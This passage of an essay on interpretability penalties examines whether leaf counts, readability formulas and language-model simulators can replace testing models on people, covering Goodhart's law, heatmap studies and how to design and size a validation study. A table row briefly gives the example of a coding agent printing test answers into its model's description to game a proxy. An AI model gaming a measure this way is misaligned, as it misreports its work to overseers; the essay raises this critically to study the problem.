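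The two best language models matched six of the human study's nine conclusions. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all the conclusions about prediction, the task closest to simulatability, but did badly on confidence. It was better at reproducing the ranking of conditions than people's actual scores. That would be enough for a training penalty, which mainly needs to rank models correctly.

However, the result comes from one experiment with two types of explanation. The best language models were identified by comparing them with the human data, so a designer without such data wouldn't know which one to choose. Size was an unreliable guide, since the smaller of two Llama models matched people better than the larger one. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also acknowledge that the original study may have been in the language models' training data.

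In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) also views automated simulation favourably. Sun cites a 2022 study by Pruthi and colleagues as evidence that a trained model can approximate how well people simulate, and notes that simulatability correlates positively with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is. The correlation with ratings is weaker support, because ratings and performance did not match in the motorway study.

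Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people and language models directly, with much less encouraging results. Readers saw a yes-or-no question and a language model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers.

| Reader | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
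|---|---|
| People | 2 points |
| Stronger language model | 15 to 16 points |
| Weaker language model | 30 to 32 points |

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 questions in each condition. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The comparison with the language models isn't exact, because the language models' averages also cover explanations by two other models. The language models could also apparently decline to answer, while people always had to guess, so part of the language models' gain may come from answering more often. Even so, a designer who relied on either language model would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

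The language model's individual predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50% if both had answered yes or no at random. Some disagreement is inevitable because people also disagree with one another, and Hong and Roth's sample was fairly small. A simulator can be useful for training without matching each answer, but it needs to identify which explanations or models help people most. Here it showed large benefits where people had almost none.

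*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that such failures should be expected when a situation differs too much from a language model's training data. If that is right, simulators' agreement with people on published experiments overstates how well they would do in a search like Agentic-imodels, which keeps producing new kinds of description. The search also selects the descriptions on which the simulator scores best, so the ones that reach people are those for which its score is most likely to overstate how well people will understand them.

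## The case for testing interpretability penalties on people

Leaf counts, fitted formulas and language-model simulators are all substitutes for testing a model on the people who will use it. How far a designer can rely on them depends partly on what the designer claims. A designer can prove that a tree has the fewest possible leaves without testing it on people, but needs such a test to support a claim that doctors can use the tree.

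### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with a model's help |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified task | Online workers predict a model's output |
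| Functionally grounded | None | A computed proxy | A program counts a tree's leaves |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the model serves its purpose, such as whether doctors catch more errors with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the model's explanations with ones people have written. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and suit more general questions, such as which explanations people follow best when short of time. Participants might predict a model's output, say what would have to change to alter it, or choose the better of two explanations, though this last task measures only preference.

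Most of the experiments on penalties and model size, including those with aliens, animals and apartments, were human-grounded. Wu and colleagues' evaluation of tree regularisation was mostly functionally grounded.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the regulariser, for example in a human-grounded experiment. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They don't say how much validation is enough, and they list the choice of proxy for each application as an open problem.

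### The argument and its premises

Written out as premises, the argument for testing penalties on people is:

1. An interpretability penalty aims to improve what people can do with a model.
2. A program computes the penalty without consulting people.
3. Different penalties favour different models.
4. Optimising a penalty favours models that score well for reasons unrelated to the aim.
5. Therefore, designers should check a penalty against people doing the relevant task before they rely on it for interpretability.

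The premise about the aim is close to a definition, since Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. The premise doesn't apply when a complexity penalty serves another purpose, such as pruning a network to save memory or shrinking coefficients to predict new cases better. A computer can check those results. If the intended readers are AI agents, as in Agentic-imodels, the designer should test the penalty on agents.

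A complexity count is also a risky substitute for testing on people because of what interpretability is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretable models when nobody can fully write down what the system should do. For example, a bank may want its loan model to be fair without being able to list every kind of unfairness, so it asks for a readable model to let somebody notice what the training objective left out. But a complexity penalty is another incomplete objective, and it can leave out what that reader needs.

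Programs compute penalties without people, although Virgolin and colleagues fitted their readability formula to people's answers. Their formula therefore has better support than one based on intuition, but the equations that the search produces still need to be tested on people.

When two penalties rank the same models differently, at least one of them is wrong for a given task and group of readers, but the other may be exactly right. The disagreement is useful mainly because it shows where a test on people would be informative. A designer can choose a tree with some confidence if every plausible penalty favours it, and can test the candidates on people if the penalties favour different trees.

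These three premises are enough to show that a claim about readers needs evidence from readers. The premise about optimisation also implies that evidence from ordinary models may be insufficient, because training with a penalty can produce unusual models.

### What optimisation does to a proxy

The premise about optimisation is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe. All four can affect interpretability penalties.

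| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy reflects the goal imperfectly, so the top scorer owes part of its score to error | A tree wins by one leaf although its questions are harder |
| Extremal | Optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal agree | A very high λ leaves a single leaf, which anyone can follow and nobody can use |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Naming a new concept shortens the rules but slows readers down |
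| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A coding agent prints the test answers in its model's description |

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Here, M could be a simplicity score and G how well people can use the model. Suppose that G and ξ are independent, both follow normal distributions, and M and G have a correlation of 0.9. The share of an improvement in M that carries over to G is then, on average, the square of the correlation, or 81%. A designer who raises the simplicity score by 10 points gains about 8 points of real usability, so optimising the proxy works well.

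Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Among the highest-scoring models, M gradually stops indicating which model has the higher G, but G still rises as M rises. They show that this result can hold even when the goal and the discrepancy are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

The result changes if very large discrepancies are more common than under a normal distribution, because the models with the highest M are then mostly those with a huge ξ. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and an exact search for the best tree is far more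 selective, since it picks one candidate from billions.

Pushing M upwards can even make the goal steadily worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies between M and G occur mostly where G is low, and G falls towards its minimum as M rises. The simplified displays in Agentic-imodels partly resemble this example, because a complicated model gains the most from a description that hides its complexity.

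The premise is therefore true only under certain conditions, and experiments have covered too few models to show which conditions hold for leaf counts or path lengths. A tree with five questions probably leaves little room for a huge discrepancy, though one obscure laboratory value could make the tree unusable for some readers. The case for testing is strongest when a program can rewrite both a model and its description, because that leaves much more room for a discrepancy.

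### Automatic scores compared with people

Two studies have checked automatic scores directly against people's performance. Both concern heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about training penalties.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared three heatmap methods on photographs of angry and happy faces. They revealed only the 5% to 60% of each photograph's pixels that a method ranked as most important. Sixty-two people and the classifier each identified the emotion in these masked photographs. People were clearly most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with the plain gradient. The classifier's accuracy gave no consistent ranking and was sometimes highest with the plain gradient.

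The automatic score was a poor guide to which pixels helped people recognise a face. But recognising a face is different from understanding the classifier, because a method could help people recognise one by outlining the eyes and mouth even if the classifier relied on something else.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring simulatability. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had studied without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks.

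| Task | Scores of the six heatmap methods |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the background | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Learning how a classifier tells two families of leaves apart | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Predicting when a classifier confuses two species of fox | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with a standard measure of faithfulness: how far the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as important are removed. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less so. Complexity, measured by the heatmap's size as a compressed image file, predicted usefulness somewhat better. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. None of these correlations is precise, because each task included only six methods.

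Counts of a model's parts have a better record than these scores. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, for example, the number of leaves closely matched people's difficulty ratings for whole trees. The heatmap studies show that a reasonable automatic score can fail, but they give no reason to think that every score does.

### How often researchers test on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method on people.

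The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "test", "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". It didn't include "study" or "participants", so it could miss an abstract that reported a "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated its method with users. That is probably a better estimate for prominent work, though it is still a small minority.

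Some of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and several others relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. These figures cover explainable AI in general, and nobody seems to have done a similar count for training penalties.

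### Cost, noise and persuasion

The most practical objection is that experiments on people are slow, expensive and noisy, while a program can count a decision tree's leaves instantly. But a designer can check a penalty once and then use it on many models of the same kind. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and put the cost of evaluating one heatmap method on one task at about $50. Testing doctors or judges is far more expensive, and even a cheap experiment can be too noisy to be informative if it has too few participants.

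Human judgement is easily swayed, as some of the preferences for longer rules showed. This is a strong objection to collecting opinions, but a weaker one to measuring performance. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments had to predict the classifier's answers without seeing the heatmaps, so a heatmap that was merely attractive would not have raised their scores. A control group shown heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did slightly worse than the group without heatmaps on two of the three tasks.

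Measuring people's performance solves the problem only if the experiment tests the task they will need to do. The people who could best simulate the apartment model were still poor at catching its worst error. A bank that wants loan officers to overrule bad predictions therefore has to test whether they do.

### Size limits, domains and new tasks

A tree with 5,000 nodes is harder to understand than one with five, and defenders of size penalties can fairly say that this needs no experiment. Limiting size may be necessary for understanding the whole model, even if it isn't sufficient. But this supports a limit more than a penalty. A bank could cap its trees at 15 leaves and choose among them based on accuracy and the meaning of their questions. A penalty of λ per leaf continues to give up accuracy for smaller trees well below any such cap, and the comparison between five nodes and 5,000 doesn't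 justify that.

Rudin and colleagues take a more flexible view of penalties, defining an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints specific to its domain. Sparsity is usually one of these constraints for tables of meaningful features, but generally not for photographs. Other domains may call for effects that run only in an expected direction, comparison with past cases, or agreement with the laws of physics. Rudin and colleagues expect designers to refine the definition with experts over several rounds, and acknowledge that the resulting model may still not be interpretable enough to use. They think a helpful measure is worth including even if nobody can give a single best definition of interpretability.

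This is sensible advice for a hospital that needs one model, because its doctors will examine the result. But their approval is weaker evidence than a test. Suh and colleagues cite work showing that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped design. Approval by one hospital's doctors is also little evidence that the same penalty would suit another hospital.

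One objection is that experimental results may not carry over to a new task either, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lage and colleagues found similar trends in a task about feeding aliens and one about giving them medicine, but the two tasks shared the same logical structure and differed mainly in wording. Colin and colleagues used tasks that differed more, and the ranking of heatmap methods changed. One of the least useful methods in the husky task was among the most useful in the leaf task.

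If results carry over poorly from one task to another, there is even less reason to trust untested proxies. A designer who uses a leaf count everywhere assumes that it suits every task without having checked it on any. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then find which tasks are similar and predict the empty cells. They suggest that the important factors might include the time available, the reader's expertise, and whether the reader needs to understand one decision or the whole model. The table would be very expensive to build, since even 20 tasks and 10 methods make 200 cells, each of which needs an experiment unless its value can be predicted.

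### Formal definitions of interpretability

A more fundamental objection is that a mathematical definition could make experiments unnecessary. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how difficult it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that no known method is fast in every case.

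| Question about a prediction | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

This matches the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models, because which is easier depends on the question being asked. Counting also stops being hard for linear classifiers when the coefficients are small whole numbers, as in medical point scores. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) apply the same approach to other types of model.

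The theory gives a reason to choose one type of model over another, but it is little help in judging penalties on size, because it compares whole types, and trees with five and 5,000 nodes belong to the same type. It also measures a computer's effort. A computer can quickly work out the output of a tree, a linear classifier or a neural network, so by this standard all three are equally easy to simulate. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, however, people simulated a tree more accurately than a logistic regression or a small network. Barceló and colleagues don't present their definition as definitive, because most definitions of interpretability refer to people.

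Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, instead start by assuming a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. They set three conditions. The model must use concepts such as "round" as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can manage. They turn each condition into an equation, which a designer can build into the model's structure or add to the training objective with its own λ. For instance, if the user can manage only straight-line relationships, the second derivative of the output with respect to the concepts must be zero.

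Barbiero and colleagues argue that once a designer has fixed these conditions, whether a model meets them is a mathematical fact that needs no user study. That is correct, and it would make claims about models easier to check. But they also say that the choice of conditions depends on the user and calls for user studies or similar evidence. The theory therefore still requires experiments, but at an earlier stage, when the designer chooses the conditions.

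The condition on what the user can manage is an example. A linear model with 1,000 concepts satisfies the equation perfectly, but nobody could work with it. A designer can limit the number of concepts, but only evidence about people can show where to set the limit. In a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts, Barbiero and colleagues found that predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them. They accept that 500 is still too many to inspect, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse. They also agree that sparsity is useful in some domains but not required in all of them.

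### Designing a validation study

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a penalty on average path length gives its loan officers more usable trees than a penalty on leaves. A sound study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the task and the measures. The officers work out each tree's answer for an applicant and say whether they would overrule it. The bank records their accuracy, their response times and how many of the tree's mistakes they catch.
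2. Decide how large a difference would matter in practice, and calculate how many people it would take to detect it.
3. Train several pairs of trees on different data sets, one tree with each penalty. The two trees in a pair should be equally accurate, and λ should be in the range that the bank would really use. A single pair would reveal more about those two trees than about the penalties.
4. Write down, before collecting any data, which tree each penalty favours, which measure matters most and which participants the analysis will exclude.
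5. Show every tree complete and in the same layout. The tree on the screen must be the one that makes the predictions.
6. Select a random sample of applicants, then add some with unusually long paths and some for whom the tree is wrong. Analyse the additions separately, so that the main averages reflect ordinary work.
7. Have each officer use both trees in a pair, in random order and with different applicants. This removes the difference between fast and slow readers and stops practice from favouring one penalty. If using one tree would teach officers about the other, assign them to separate groups and recruit more of them.
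8. Include some applications that officers judge without any tree, to find out whether either tree improves their decisions.
9. Report all the measures, including any on which the favoured penalty does worse, and repeat the study with new officers before relying on the result.

A penalty might pass on one measure and fail on another. If officers are faster with the short-path trees but catch fewer mistakes, path length is a good proxy for how quickly they work but a bad one for how well they oversee the model.

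### How many people a study needs

When each person uses both trees, the approximate number of people needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / difference)²

The difference is the true average gap in response time between the trees, and the spread is the standard deviation of that gap across people. The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Without rounding those two figures, the squared bracket is about 7.85.

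If the spread is 20 seconds, detecting a 5-second difference requires 7.85 × (20/5)² = 125.6, or about 126 people. The last column of the table uses the $1.40 that Colin and colleagues paid each participant.

| True difference | People needed | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 32 | $45 |
| 5 seconds | 126 | $176 |
| 2 seconds | 785 | $1,099 |
| 1 second | 3,140 | $4,396 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. A study with 30 people would miss a real 5-second difference about 72% of the time, so finding "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there is none.

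Small changes in size are therefore very hard to test one at a time. In the alien experiments, each extra line added about one second. With this much variation, it would take about 3,140 people to show that a seven-line list is quicker to use than an eight-line one. Few researchers could recruit that many online workers for one comparison, and no hospital could recruit that many of its own doctors.

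Comparing sizes that are far apart is more practical. If lists of two and ten lines differ by 8 seconds, about 50 people are enough to detect the difference. Dividing the difference by eight gives an estimate of the time each line adds, provided that time rises steadily with length, which researchers can check by including a list of six lines. Asking each person more questions also helps. If the spread came entirely from chance variation between single questions, averaging 16 questions per model would cut it from 20 seconds to 5, and detecting a one-second difference would take about 197 people. But some people benefit more from a shorter list than others do, and extra questions don't remove that part of the spread.

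A designer choosing between seven lines and eight should probably not run the experiment. Even over 100,000 cases a year, a difference of one second per case adds up to only 28 hours. Accuracy, or whether readers recognise the condition in the extra line, is a better basis for the choice. But training with a penalty involves this kind of choice for every line or leaf.
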